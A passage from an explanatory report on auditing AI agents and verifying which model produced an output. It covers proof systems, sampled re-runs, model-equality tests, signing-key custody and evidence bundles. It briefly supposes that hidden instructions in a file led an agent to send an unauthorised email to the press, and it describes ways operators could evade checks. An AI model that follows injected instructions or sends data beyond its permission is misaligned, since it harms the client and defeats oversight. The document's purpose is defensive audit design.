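The speeds are not directly comparable because the systems prove different things. As Solberg points out, a FlashProve proof by default checks a single token, the model's top choice after the preceding text. FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply by a looser standard, but it still accepts a reply that the operator cut short. A Sable proof covers every generated token and the rule for stopping. If the model chooses tokens at random, the proof also covers those choices, based on a seed that the operator can't pick.

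Solberg works for a company that competes in this field, but Anthropic acknowledges several of the same limits. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists a maximum context of 1,024 tokens, whole-number arithmetic and no random sampling.

FlashProve hides the model's weights. Sable is not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal enough to reconstruct the weights. Sable therefore suits models with public weights, because the verifier can compute the commitment independently.

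Proving an inference still takes far longer than running it. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a run of Qwen2.5-32B as its own software takes to run the model, and Solberg puts the price of a proof at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve has an overhead of 72 to 94 times per GPU compared with ordinary serving software. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae.

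Some published figures are hard to check. According to Infobae, the start-up Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second but has not released its code. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* adds that the company labels its benchmarks as alpha results.

To settle disputes about past replies, an operator could store each prompt, seed and reply and prove only the replies that somebody challenges. This works only if the operator served the exact whole-number version of the model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions and scores 81.8% on MMLU, a knowledge test, against 83.2% for the original. Because the two versions can give different replies, an operator that served the original can't later prove its replies with Sable.

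In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid this problem by proving replies from ordinary serving software, including random sampling. The proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model roughly one-fiftieth the size of Qwen2.5-32B, took 450.2 seconds on a GPU. Song is an independent researcher working alone, and part of the argument that the proofs reveal no secrets is unfinished.

### Repeat a sample of the work

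Re-running is a method that takes less computation. A third party that both sides trust receives the model, checks it against the commitment, and regenerates some of the operator's outputs from the stored prompts and settings. Each check takes about as much computation as the original run, but the third party sees both the model and the data.

If a fraction f of all outputs is false and the third party checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

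P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of the outputs are false and a verifier checks 300 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false output is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If false outputs are rarer, the verifier needs a larger sample to have the same chance.

| False outputs | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

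Sampling therefore works well for catching an operator that routinely uses a cheaper model, but it will probably miss an isolated event such as tx-23. If one output in 10,000 is false, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it.

The operator must commit to the full list of outputs before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise it could replace a false output once it knew which ones the third party would check. The draw also has to be random and outside the operator's control.

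The formula assumes that every check is perfect. If a check detects only 80% of false outputs, the chance of finding one in the example drops from 95% to 91%. A check that wrongly rejects 1% of honest outputs would raise about three false alarms in a sample of 300, so the claim's decision rule has to specify how many rejections count as a violation.

Sampling can also reduce the cost of proofs while keeping the model secret. At Solberg's price, proofs for 10,000 replies of 4,096 tokens would cost $640, and proofs for 300 of them about $19. Scaramuzza and colleagues measured an average of 1.49 milliseconds per output when they proved one logistic regression output in a thousand, compared with 594 milliseconds for a full proof. This is about a 400-fold reduction, although they describe it as four orders of magnitude. Even the 400-fold figure is uncertain, because each test run had only 300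 inputs and most runs at that rate would include no proof.

### Why an honest repeat can give a different answer

Computers usually run language models with floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, then adds 0.4 again and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

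A language model performs billions of additions, and their order can depend on the software and on how many other requests the machine is handling. A different order can slightly change the results. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, that small change can alter which one the model picks, and every later token is then based on different text. Simply checking whether two replies match would therefore wrongly flag many honest operators.

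To stop one differing token from affecting later ones, the third party can give the model the operator's reply up to each position and check only the next token. Even then, the tokens are unlikely to match at every position. Solberg reports that FlashProve's whole-number model disagreed with the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. At 6.8%, if the disagreements were independent, only about one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary inference matched at every position.

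Checkers therefore need to allow for small differences between runs. In TOPLOC, a method Jack Min Ong and colleagues published in 2025, the operator stores a fingerprint of the largest values inside the model, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The third party recomputes those values and accepts differences within set limits. To set the limits, the researchers measured how much honest runs differ across types of GPU and software. They then tested whether changing the model, prompt or precision produced differences beyond those limits. In their tests, the method never rejected an honest run or accepted a changed one.

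Song calibrated limits for five models on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and had no false rejections in 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations. That is reassuring for honest operators, but a limit that accepted everything would also produce no false rejections. A verifier also needs to know how often altered models pass, and should ask for tests in which someone deliberately made small changes to stay within the limit.

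### Test the public interface for a change of model

If a service is public, an outsider can look for an undisclosed change without the operator's help. The outsider sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a reference copy of the model, then uses a statistical test to judge whether the two sets of replies could come from the same source. If the model's weights are secret, the outsider can use replies saved from an earlier date as the reference.

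Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed such a test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). With an average of ten samples per prompt, its median chance of detecting a real change was 77.4% across various alterations. They applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave replies with a different distribution from those produced by Meta's published weights.

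A positive result doesn't show what changed. The provider may have used a cheaper model, reduced the precision or added a hidden instruction. A negative result is even weaker evidence because the test misses about a quarter of typical changes.

A provider can also make a change harder to detect by sending only a tenth of requests to the cheaper model. The average difference is then ten times smaller, so a test that compares averages needs roughly a hundred times as many samples. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Will Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based only on text struggled to detect subtle changes and providers that mixed models.

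These tests can't reach back to March unless somebody saved replies then, and a firm's internal email agent has no public interface to test.

### Cost, secrecy and trust

| Method | Extra cost | Who learns the model or data | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment opened later | One hash | The person who checks the opening | The record of when the operator published it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | 72 to 94 times ordinary inference for FlashProve | Nobody beyond the public input and output | The mathematics, the checking software and the source of the commitment |
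| Re-running a sample | About one extra run for each output checked | The third party learns both | The third party, the random draw and the tolerance |
| Statistical test | Many queries, which the outsider pays for | Nobody | That the provider treats testers like other customers |
| Attested hardware | 1.05 to 2.13 times ordinary inference in older tests on image models | Nobody, if the hardware holds | The chip maker and whoever can reach the machine |

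Parties that don't trust one another can also compute jointly on data that none of them sees in full, or run a model on encrypted data. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) builds verification on these techniques. Both add significant overhead, and joint computation depends on the parties not colluding.

Proofs require the least trust in people, but they require trust in software. FlashProve has two verifiers, a fast one and a slow reference version written in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Help Net Security reports that the two agreed on every test proof, but Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, its Lean protocol and its running code all describe the same system. In an important dispute, the person checking the proof can also run the slow version.

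Proofs may also need to remain secure over time. A large quantum computer could break the mathematics behind the proofs in the ZKMLOps tests, which would let someone forge them. Sable and FlashProve rely on hashes, which researchers expect to resist quantum attacks better.

The bank can already produce a zero-knowledge proof for every decision its small model makes. For a large language model, re-running a sample of replies is the practical choice if both sides can agree on a third party. If they can't, the operator can prove either a sample of replies or only the disputed ones, provided it serves a version of the model that the proof system supports.

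### A correct result from the wrong input

All these methods check that a model or rule turned an input into an output. If the bank's clerk typed an income of 13,000 euros instead of 31,000, the proof of the applicant's low score is still valid. In Kroll and colleagues' design, the applicant can discover the error because she sees her own data, but she couldn't if the bank published only the proof.

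Much of an agent's input comes from tools and documents rather than from a user. Solberg warns that text the server adds after the prompt, such as a tool's output or a retrieved document, counts as part of the proven input only if the client can check where it came from. As with attestation, a valid proof can't rule out that hidden instructions in a file led the documented model to write tx-23. Nor does it establish that anyone had given permission for the email or that sending it didn't harm the client.

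## Decide whose keys to trust and who should hold them

Suppose the firm sends a client one file about tx-23, containing the agent's log, a signed grant from the authorization server, the gateway's delivery record and the verification keys for all three. Even if every signature is valid, the firm could have created a new key pair, labelled the public key "authorization server" and signed a false grant with the matching private key. The client couldn't tell from the file, because the keys came with the records they are meant to check.

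Before a verifier can rely on receipts, checkpoints or hardware reports, someone has to decide which keys to accept. A sensible decision depends on who holds those keys.

### Four powers over keys

When people say that a company "holds the keys" to an agent's records, they may mean any of four powers:

- It signs records. With the authorization server's signing key, a company can issue any grant it likes, including a false one.
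- It publishes verification keys. The company that runs the directory of keys can list its own key under the server's name.
- It decides which keys count. Verifiers work from a trust list of accepted keys and issuers, and whoever maintains the list can add or remove an entry.
- It decrypts records. A decryption key lets a company read encrypted records, or refuse to, but doesn't let it sign anything.

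These powers often belong to different organisations. On the web, certificate authorities sign the certificates that identify websites, but browser makers decide which authorities to accept. In Sello, Figuera's protocol in which services sign receipts for an agent's calls, a "trust root operator" signs the registry of the services' keys, and only the agent's owner can decrypt the receipts. The operator can't read any receipt, but it could list its own key under a bank's name and then forge receipts from that bank that would pass every check.

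An outsider is in the weakest position to verify records when the operator both signs them and supplies the keys for checking them, and nobody else keeps a trust list. The client in the opening example is in this position.

### How to check a key

Alshammari and Bahsi (2026), in *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, set out what a reviewer needs to know about keys when organisations dispute what their agents did. For the March emails, their requirements lead to this procedure:

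1. Before relying on the firm's file, get a fingerprint (a hash) of each trust anchor through a separate channel, such as a meeting or a regulator's published list. Compare the keys in the file with those fingerprints.
2. Establish who owned each key and what that owner could sign with it. The gateway's key may sign delivery records but not grants.
3. Check that the key was valid on the date in question. A key that expired in June can still check a signature from March.
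4. Follow every rotation, which is the replacement of an old key by a new one. Each new key needs its own identifier and an authenticated record of the change, and the old public key must remain available with its dates.
5. Look for revocations. The record should identify the key, who withdrew it, when the withdrawal took effect and any period in which a thief is known to have had it.
6. Settle which clock decides whether a signature came before a revocation.

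The software that Alshammari and Bahsi built leaves most of this to people. It looks up keys in a registry included in the evidence file, and it doesn't automate revocation checks or compare anchors with fingerprints from elsewhere. They say they assume the registry is authentic. If the software accepts a file, someone still has to establish that the registry is genuine and that its keys were valid at the time.

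The first step is easiest before any dispute. A client can ask for the fingerprints when it signs the contract and attach them as an annex. If it waits until after tx-23, the firm will be supplying the keys used to decide a complaint against itself.

### The signing key stolen from Microsoft

A signature can be mathematically valid even when the key has the wrong role and is years out of date. In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that the group had forged login tokens with a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016.

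Microsoft had meant to retire that key in March 2021. It replaced the signing keys for consumer accounts by hand, but stopped replacing them in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic alerts to staff about the age of active keys.

The key should also have worked only for consumer mail. At customers' request, Microsoft had begun listing its consumer and business keys at one address, but it had not adequately updated its token-checking software to tell the two kinds of key apart, so the business mail service accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. The software would have rejected the forged tokens if it had enforced either the key's intended role or its planned retirement date.

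The US State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. On 15 June it noticed unusual access in a log that was available only with a premium licence. Further investigation showed that the tokens had not come from Microsoft's identity system, the only system that should have issued them.

A verifier can check an agent's grants the same way. If a grant is dated March but doesn't appear in the authorization server's complete log for that month, the grant is suspect even though its signature is valid. This works only if nobody who might have the signing key can alter the log.

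The review also shows that a company may know little about its own keys, so an operator's account of how it lost a key needs checking as much as its logs do. Microsoft examined 46 hypotheses and, nine months later, still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key. In September 2023 it said the key had probably leaked in a file saved during a system crash. It soon realised that it had no evidence of such a file, but didn't correct the statement until March 2024.

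### Which clock decides after a theft

A thief with a signing key can put any date on a forged record, so verifiers that accept everything dated before the key was revoked will accept backdated forgeries. When checking a receipt against a revocation, Sello therefore ignores the signer's date and uses the time the transparency log added the receipt. A receipt signed with a revoked key passes only if this log time, t_log, is earlier than the revocation time, t_rev.

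Suppose someone steals a service's key on 3 March and the service revokes it on 20 March. The table compares the two rules.

| Receipt | Signer's date | Log's time | Result by signer's date | Result by log's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, before the theft | 1 March | 1 March | Accept | Accept |
| Forged after revocation and backdated | 1 March | 25 March | Accept | Reject |
| Forged before revocation | 10 March | 10 March | Accept | Accept |
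| Genuine, but logged late | 19 March | 21 March | Accept | Reject |

The log's clock stops the backdated forgery, but not the one from 10 March. Figuera acknowledges this gap between theft and revocation. The service could set the revocation time back to 3 March, but that would also reject every genuine receipt from the following 17 days. It would also need to know when the key was stolen, and Microsoft never found out when it lost its own key.

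A better option is to record the suspected period of compromise separately, as Alshammari and Bahsi require. The verifier can then treat receipts from 3 to 20 March as doubtful and look for a second record of each action before relying on its receipt.

The late receipt in the last row is a realistic problem because Figuera suggests that services submit receipts in the background after answering the agent. A service that does this should submit any waiting receipts before it announces a revocation, if it still controls the key.

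Using the log's time means trusting the log's operator to set it honestly. Alshammari and Bahsi warn that the signer of a checkpoint supplies its creation time, so that time isn't independent evidence of when anything happened. Their software still uses it to judge whether a grant had expired, so a log operator who reports a false time could make an expired grant look current. A witness would limit this by adding its own time when it countersigns a checkpoint.

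The principle behind Figuera's rule dates back to at least 2001, when the timestamping standard RFC 3161 included the example of using an outside timestamp to show that a signature came before a revocation. Figuera presents the rule as new, which may be true for agents' receipts.

### DigiNotar and the limits of a hardware module

Many companies keep signing keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that uses a key without letting anyone copy it. DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, had one, but an intruder who entered its network in June 2011 still obtained false certificates for Google and other sites.

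*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the report of an investigation for the Dutch government, found that the intruder had taken control of all eight of DigiNotar's certificate management servers. Staff used smart cards to activate the keys in the hardware security module (HSM), and while a key was active, anyone in control of the server could request signatures with it. DigiNotar could produce almost no records of when staff had used the cards. An operator's claim that its keys never leave the hardware addresses copying, but the verifier also needs to know who could use the hardware to sign.

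The servers kept their logs on the same machines, and the intruder had tampered with the logs. Investigators identified 531 false certificates but couldn't rule out others. The software could also have issued false certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. Because investigators couldn't reliably tell the two apart, the rules for certificate authorities required revoking every certificate from the affected authorities, including those of honest customers. The authorities themselves had to be removed from the trust lists.

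DigiNotar's delay in disclosing the breach made the harm worse. The company noticed the breach on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the intrusion. But it had missed a certificate for google.com, which someone used to intercept traffic from about 300,000 users, nearly all in Iran, until the certificate became public knowledge on 28 August. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises DigiNotar for not immediately telling its customers or the authorities.

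Within a week of that disclosure, DigiNotar's board appointed an operational director who acted for the Dutch state. The company then went bankrupt. A verifier who relies on a key therefore needs to know who controlled it on the relevant date, because the company's name may stay on the trust list after the people running it have changed.

An authorization server that signs grants for AI agents could fail in the same way. If an intruder can request signatures and edit the server's only log, every grant from that period becomes doubtful. A list of issued grants with outside checkpoints would at least let the firm keep relying on grants logged before the intrusion.

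### A revocation that the checkers ignored

In August 2025, Nikon added a feature to its Z6 III camera that signs each photograph under C2PA, a standard for recording where an image came from. The photographer Adam Horshack soon got a camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains how he did this without stealing the signing key. He put the image data into a raw photo file and used the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which signed the result as if the camera had taken it.

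Nikon suspended the service, but a camera that already had a certificate could keep signing pictures until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud. Nikon then revoked all the certificates it had issued, so honest photographers also lost the proof of origin for their pictures.

Even then, the standard checking software didn't look for a revocation by default, and the pug picture failed only when that check was switched on. According to heise online's *Photo news*, other checking sites went on accepting the falsified images.

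An agent's harness can produce the same result as the camera if it passes invented text to a component that signs whatever it receives. The failed revocation is easier to guard against. A verifier should ask whether the checking program looked for revocations, and should test it with a record signed by a key known to be revoked. A program that works offline also needs a saved, dated copy of the revocation list.

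### What each holder could do

The table lists the risks when different parties hold keys for an agent's records. "Software vendor" means a vendor that manages its customers' signing keys.

| Holder | Could forge | Could withhold | Could read | If it fails, closes or receives a state order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Any entry in its own log | The whole log | Everything | It may lose the keys or have to alter records, but outside checkpoints expose later changes |
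| Software vendor | Logs for every customer | Signatures and key records | Whatever its service stores | One theft or order can affect all its customers, including those abroad |
| Gateway | Deliveries and refusals | Entries for particular actions | Unencrypted traffic that passes through it | The log has a gap, and actions may go by another route |
| Receiving service | Receipts for calls to itself | Its receipts | The calls it receives | A theft affects only its own receipts, and old ones remain checkable if someone archived its public key |
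| Authorization server | Grants and approvals | Grants and revocations | Who approved what | A stolen key can create permission for almost anything |
| Independent witness | A countersignature on a false history | Countersignatures | Hashes and sizes | New checkpoints lack its countersignature, so readers need other witnesses |
| Regulator | Nothing, if it has only a decryption key | Its copies and findings | Every record encrypted to it | A theft or another agency's demand could expose many firms |
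| Hardware maker | Reports of software that never ran | Certificates and security updates | Nothing directly, though a forged report could trick someone into sending secrets | Every machine of that type becomes doubtful |

No single party can safely have all four powers. The operator has to be able to read its own records, so it is the party outsiders least want controlling the trust list. A witness sees almost nothing, so it is well suited to guarding the log's history but cannot judge whether an entry is true.

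Government orders matter most where one key holder serves many firms. A court could order a vendor to sign a false record or stay silent about a seized key, and the vendor's customers abroad might never find out. If witnesses in three countries have to countersign the log, a single government would find it harder to rewrite, although it could still order the operator to write a false entry in the first place.

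### Operator-held keys with outside witnesses

In the arrangement closest to current practice, the operator keeps the signing keys. RTAPulse's *Whose hash, whose key, whose pin*, a practitioner note with no named author, argues that a regulated firm should create its log-signing key in a hardware security module (HSM) that only the firm controls. If the software vendor manages the key, a signature shows that the vendor's software ran, but the firm can't show that it controlled the log.

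That reasoning suits a firm that has to answer for its records, but it doesn't reassure someone who suspects the firm. Sole custody does help an outsider by making it harder for the firm to blame a vendor for an embarrassing entry.

Outside witnesses solve part of the problem by holding checkpoints of the log, which expose later rewriting. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* describes a commercial version from Traefik Labs, which makes gateway software. The customer keeps the log, and a separately administered witness receives the checkpoints. The company says customers can put their own risk team or an auditor in charge of the witness.

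Operators can adopt this without cooperation from the services their agents call and without moving confidential records. But the witness can't detect an entry that was false from the start, so the verifier still needs a second record.

### Receiver-held keys

Sello avoids that weakness because the services that receive the agent's calls hold the signing keys. A stolen key can forge receipts from only one service, which limits the damage.

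The drawback is that the verifier now has to know the keys of every service an agent might call. Sello's first version lists them in a single file signed by the trust root operator. Owners may keep a copy for up to 24 hours, so they could accept a key for up to a day after it was revoked. Figuera calls the file a stopgap and mentions three replacements: identities tied to existing login systems, keys published through the internet's domain name system, or a public log of certificates for services. Each would transfer the power to publish keys from the trust root operator to someone else.

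In the first version, if the owner loses its decryption key, nobody can ever read the past receipts. A firm accused of misconduct might benefit from such a loss. Figuera proposes a version that gives a regulator a second decryption key. This would solve the problem, but the regulator's key would open records from many firms at once and become an obvious target.

A firm could instead leave a spare decryption key with an independent custodian, under a contract specifying who may use it and when. The verifier would have to trust the custodian to keep the key safe and release it, but a single theft would expose only one firm.

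### Public custody and the internet's root key

The domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, manages its most important key more openly. A security extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to the system's answers, and programs called resolvers check them, starting from one trust anchor, the root key.

Verisign and the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) share the work. Verisign generates the operational keys that sign the daily data. CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that Verisign sends the public halves of these keys to IANA a month or two before each ceremony. IANA, part of the non-profit ICANN, then signs them with the root key in front of community representatives and external auditors. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* says that ceremonies usually take place four times a year and that each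 covers three months of operational keys.

According to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), the DNSSEC root key stays inside hardware security modules (HSMs) that are never connected to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering. Activating an HSM takes three of its seven smart cards. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* assigns this task to community members who aren't staff, while two other people open separate safes, one for the HSMs and one for the credentials that activate them. IANA also publishes the scripts, audit logs and photographs from the key ceremonies, according to its *DNSSEC Information*.

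An agent's gateway may sign thousands of records an hour, too many to hold a signing ceremony for each. An industry body could instead keep a root key offline and use it once a quarter to sign the current keys of gateways, authorization servers and witnesses. A stolen gateway key would then work only until the end of the quarter, even if nobody noticed the theft, provided that verifiers checked its expiry date against an outside clock. Microsoft's key, by contrast, remained usable for more than two years after its planned retirement date.

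The root key's custodians also give verifiers a long time to prepare for a new key. IANA released the next key in July 2024. Its *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* lists 11 January 2025 as the date the key entered the system and 11 October 2026 as the planned date for the switch. Resolvers that update automatically must see a new key for 30 days before they trust it, which gives the rightful holder time to object if a thief has introduced the key.

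Even so, nobody can be sure that every verifier is ready. ICANN said in July 2026 that more than 95% of the resolvers that report their status had accepted the new key. Any resolver without the key at the switch would be unable to look up any addresses. IANA had planned the first such change for October 2017, but it took place in 2018. Verisign's *2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026) reports that few resolvers sent status signals before that first change, and that the signals often contradicted one another. Some resolvers reported keys that had never been used for the root.

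DNS resolvers need only current answers, so IANA plans to revoke the old root key in January 2027 and remove it from the system in March. This practice doesn't carry over to disputes about agents, because a verifier who examines an email years later needs the trust anchor from when it was sent, with proof of the anchor's dates. An authority for agents' keys would have to archive every old anchor.

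Public custody also can't stop the firm from using an approved gateway key to sign a false delivery record.

### Threshold signing

In threshold signing, each of n holders has a share of the signing key. Any m of them can sign together, but fewer cannot, and nobody ever has the whole key. The smart cards for the root key achieve something similar more simply, since the complete key is stored in an HSM that the cards switch on.

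When m of n key holders must sign, raising m makes forgery harder but deadlock more likely. Forging a signature takes m colluding holders, and blocking one takes n − m + 1 holders who refuse or disappear. With a threshold of three out of seven, three holders can forge a signature and five can block one. With a threshold of five, forgery takes five holders, but the loss of three stops all signing.

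Help Net Security's *Asqav* describes an open-source toolkit that can require a minimum number of approvals before an agent takes a critical action. The toolkit also attaches a timestamp from an outside source to each signature. These claims come from the toolkit's author, and the article reports no independent test.

Collecting several approvals is too slow for routine tool calls. It suits rare decisions with wide effects, such as adding an issuer to the trust list, revoking a gateway's key or letting an agent make a very large payment. Requiring more approvers doesn't prevent them from approving a request without reading it.

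The firm in the email case could let each system sign its own records, have witnesses outside the firm countersign the logs, and require several outside parties to approve changes to the list of accepted keys. This would add little time per email because the slow steps happen rarely. The client would still depend on the firm's gateway and authorization server for the truth of each entry, and only receiver-held keys would reduce that dependence.

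### When separate keys are not independent

All of these arrangements assume that the holders are actually independent, which a verifier can't tell from the signatures. Suppose an intruder has a 5% chance each year of taking over any one witness. If three witnesses are independent, the chance of losing all three in a year is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If one administrator runs all three, a single stolen password may be enough to take them all over, which would raise the chance to about 5%.

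Alshammari and Bahsi report that their prototype has one key for the log and another for the witness, but the same process uses both, under shared administration. The witness part of the program also signs checkpoints without first checking that entries have only been added to the log. A valid second signature therefore shows only that the program used a second key. They leave it to whoever deploys the system to find a witness from another organisation.

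DigiNotar made the same mistake on a larger scale. It had eight certificate servers and 24 network segments, but one intruder reached all eight.

Key holders in separate departments or companies may still not be independent. A firm's risk team may have its own servers and keys, which protects against a dishonest engineer, but the chief executive can give orders to both the risk team and the engineers. An outside auditor is better able to refuse such orders, unless most of its income comes from the firm. Two companies that rent servers through the same cloud account, or run the same faulty signing software, can fail at the same time without colluding.

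A verifier can find out much of this by asking a few questions about each pair of key holders:

- Can any one person reset the passwords or replace the software of both?
- Does either pay, employ or own the other?
- Do they depend on the same data centre, cloud account or signing program?
- Could one court or government give orders to both?
- Has either ever publicly refused to sign something?

The root-key ceremonies do well on several of these questions. Verisign and IANA are separate organisations, and the card holders are from different countries and aren't IANA staff. But they all use equipment and buildings that IANA provides, so outsiders still rely on the published records and third-party audits to judge whether a ceremony was sound.

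When reporting on tx-23, the verifier should state how many separate administrations control the keys that made the signatures. If the agent's log, the grant log, the gateway's log and the witness's checkpoints all come from departments of the firm, the verifier should count only one administration, even though the file has four signatures.

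## Combine the evidence and reach a verdict

After working through the March emails, a verifier has several separate results. The hash chain is intact, the gateway's log covers the whole month, the grants have valid signatures, and the keys match fingerprints obtained before the dispute. Reporting that nine checks out of ten succeeded is not enough for a verdict.

Such a total can mislead, because each finding depends on particular checks. To find that tx-19 met policy P-7, the verifier needs an authentic delivery record and an authentic grant. The grant must match the recipient and attachment in the record, and a person must have approved it before the agent sent the email. If the verifier can't establish that the signing key belongs to the authorization server, the finding fails, even if every other signature is valid and the hardware report about the model is perfect.

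*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes an automated checking system that ranks results as refuted, unverified, partial or verified. The system gives an intermediate conclusion the weakest result among those the conclusion depends on. If the grant for tx-19 is verified but the delivery record is unverified, a conclusion that depends on both is unverified.

An outside verifier can't apply the rule mechanically. A forged signature invalidates one grant, but another, valid grant may exist, so the verifier needs a complete grant log before concluding that the agent had no permission. The paper's verdict is also "unverified" when only records support the final outcome. An outsider with only records could never support a claim under that rule, so the outsider has to ask who wrote each record and who could have changed it.

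### What an evidence bundle holds

Alshammari and Bahsi built an offline verifier that automatically combines checks on messages between agents of different organisations. Their example is a healthcare workflow with four events. A family doctor's agent refers a patient to a consultant, the consultant's agent orders an MRI scan, the laboratory's agent returns the result, and an agent then submits an insurance claim.

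For each event, the software saves an evidence bundle, which contains the records and proofs that a reviewer will need if the original systems are unavailable or the reviewer doesn't trust them. Every bundle includes the message, the sender's signature, an inclusion proof and a signed checkpoint. It may also include the other items in the table.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
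|---|---|---|
| Sender's signature | The holder of the sender's key signed this message | Whether anyone logged or received it |
| Inclusion proof and signed checkpoint | The log contained the message | Whether the receiver accepted it |
| Witness's countersignature | The witness's key endorsed this checkpoint | Whether the message reached anyone |
| Consistency proof | The log only grew between two checkpoints | Whether other readers saw a different history |
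| Delegation chain | The sender had delegated authority | Whether anyone completed the task |
| Receiver's signed receipt | The receiver admitted the message for processing | Whether anyone read it or acted on it |

Some evidence is in separate files. To check an insurance claim, the reviewer also needs the bundle for the MRI result that the claim relies on. A shared file contains the checkpoints that the witness has signed over time.

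The bundles are small enough that an operator can't reasonably cite storage costs as a reason not to keep them. An insurance claim and its MRI result together take up a median of about 12 kilobytes, and the shared file of 1,200 checkpoints takes up 1.3 megabytes.

### How a policy profile sets the required checks

A policy profile lists the checks that a bundle must pass. Every profile requires the software to check the bundle's format, the match between the message and its hash, the sender's signature, the inclusion proof and the checkpoint's signature. A profile can also require a witness's countersignature, a consistency proof, a valid delegation chain and a search for the checkpoint in the witness's file. A separate setting controls whether the receiver must have signed a receipt.

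The software accepts a bundle only if every required check succeeds. Otherwise it rejects the bundle and names the first check that failed. If CP(P) is the set of checks that profile P requires, B is the bundle and φ is a check, the rule is

Accept_P(B) ⇔ φ(B) = 1 for every φ in CP(P).

An accepted bundle may support some statements about the event and not others. Each statement c has a set of necessary checks, Req(c). The bundle supports c only if the profile P includes all of these checks (Req(c) ⊆ CP(P)) and they all succeed. If the profile omits the delegation check, an accepted bundle supports no conclusion about authority, even when the file contains a flawless delegation chain.

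Adding a requirement to a profile can cause an accepted bundle to be rejected but never a rejected one to be accepted, so a party that wants a bundle accepted has a reason to choose a weak profile. Alshammari and Bahsi warn that passing a weaker profile doesn't establish compliance with the policy the organisations originally agreed for the event.

Their prototype doesn't prevent this. It reads four of the requirements from settings on the reviewer's machine, and each is off by default. It can preserve the settings that applied when the bundle was created, but the verifier doesn't compare them with the reviewer's settings. The organisations therefore have to agree on a profile for each kind of event and archive every version.

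A "reject" result also needs interpretation. The software returns it for both a forged signature and a missing file, and a missing file may be nobody's fault. Under the three verdicts for auditable claims, a rejection usually leaves the event undecidable until the reviewer knows why the check failed.

### Why a log entry does not prove delivery

An inclusion proof connects a message to a log, but it doesn't prove that the receiver accepted the message. In the prototype's tests, the receiving software added ten messages to the log, then refused them because they didn't meet the workflow's conditions for earlier events.

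Alshammari and Bahsi therefore accept only an explicit receipt as evidence that the receiver admitted a message. The receiver's signature covers the message, the decision to admit it, the policy and version that applied, and the time. A web server's success code doesn't count, nor does later storage or forwarding of the message. Even a valid receipt doesn't show that a person read the message or that the receiver carried out the request.

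For tx-23, the gateway's log is evidence that the email left the firm for the press address. If the firm and the journalist disagreed about whether the newspaper had accepted it, they would need a record from the newspaper's side. The March claim doesn't depend on whether the newspaper accepted the email, because P-7 regulates what the agent sends.

### Testing the verifier on synthetic cases

The evaluation used 1,200 valid bundles, mainly to measure speed. They came from 300 synthetic healthcare cases with four events each. With every check on, the software took a median of 930 milliseconds to verify an insurance claim. Without the search of the witness's file it took 352 milliseconds, because that search reads the whole file twice and checks two signatures for every record. Dropping the requirement for a countersignature, a consistency proof or a delegation chain made no clear difference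 to speed.

To test whether the software detected faults, the researchers created 17 faulty cases, each by making one change to a valid bundle. In 14 cases they altered something, such as a signature, a checkpoint or the scope of a delegation. In the other three they removed evidence that the profile required. The software rejected all 17.

That result is encouraging but narrow, because a forger who alters only one item is easy to catch. Later tests used genuine evidence in the wrong place, which is harder to detect. The software rejected 240 of 250 such substitutions. The other ten had a delegation chain from a different message, and the software accepted them because the profile in use skipped the delegation check.

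In another substitution, the researchers replaced the MRI result on which an insurance claim relied with a different valid result for the same case and examination. The software accepted the substitute in all 50 tests, and in another 50 in a follow-up, because it checked that the result was authentic and concerned the right examination, but not that the claim relied on it. To fix this, the researchers had the sender sign a reference to the exact earlier message, and the corrected software rejected all 200 bundles with the wrong one.

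Of 400 damaged input files, 280 also caused errors that the software didn't handle. After it was repaired, the software rejected all 400.

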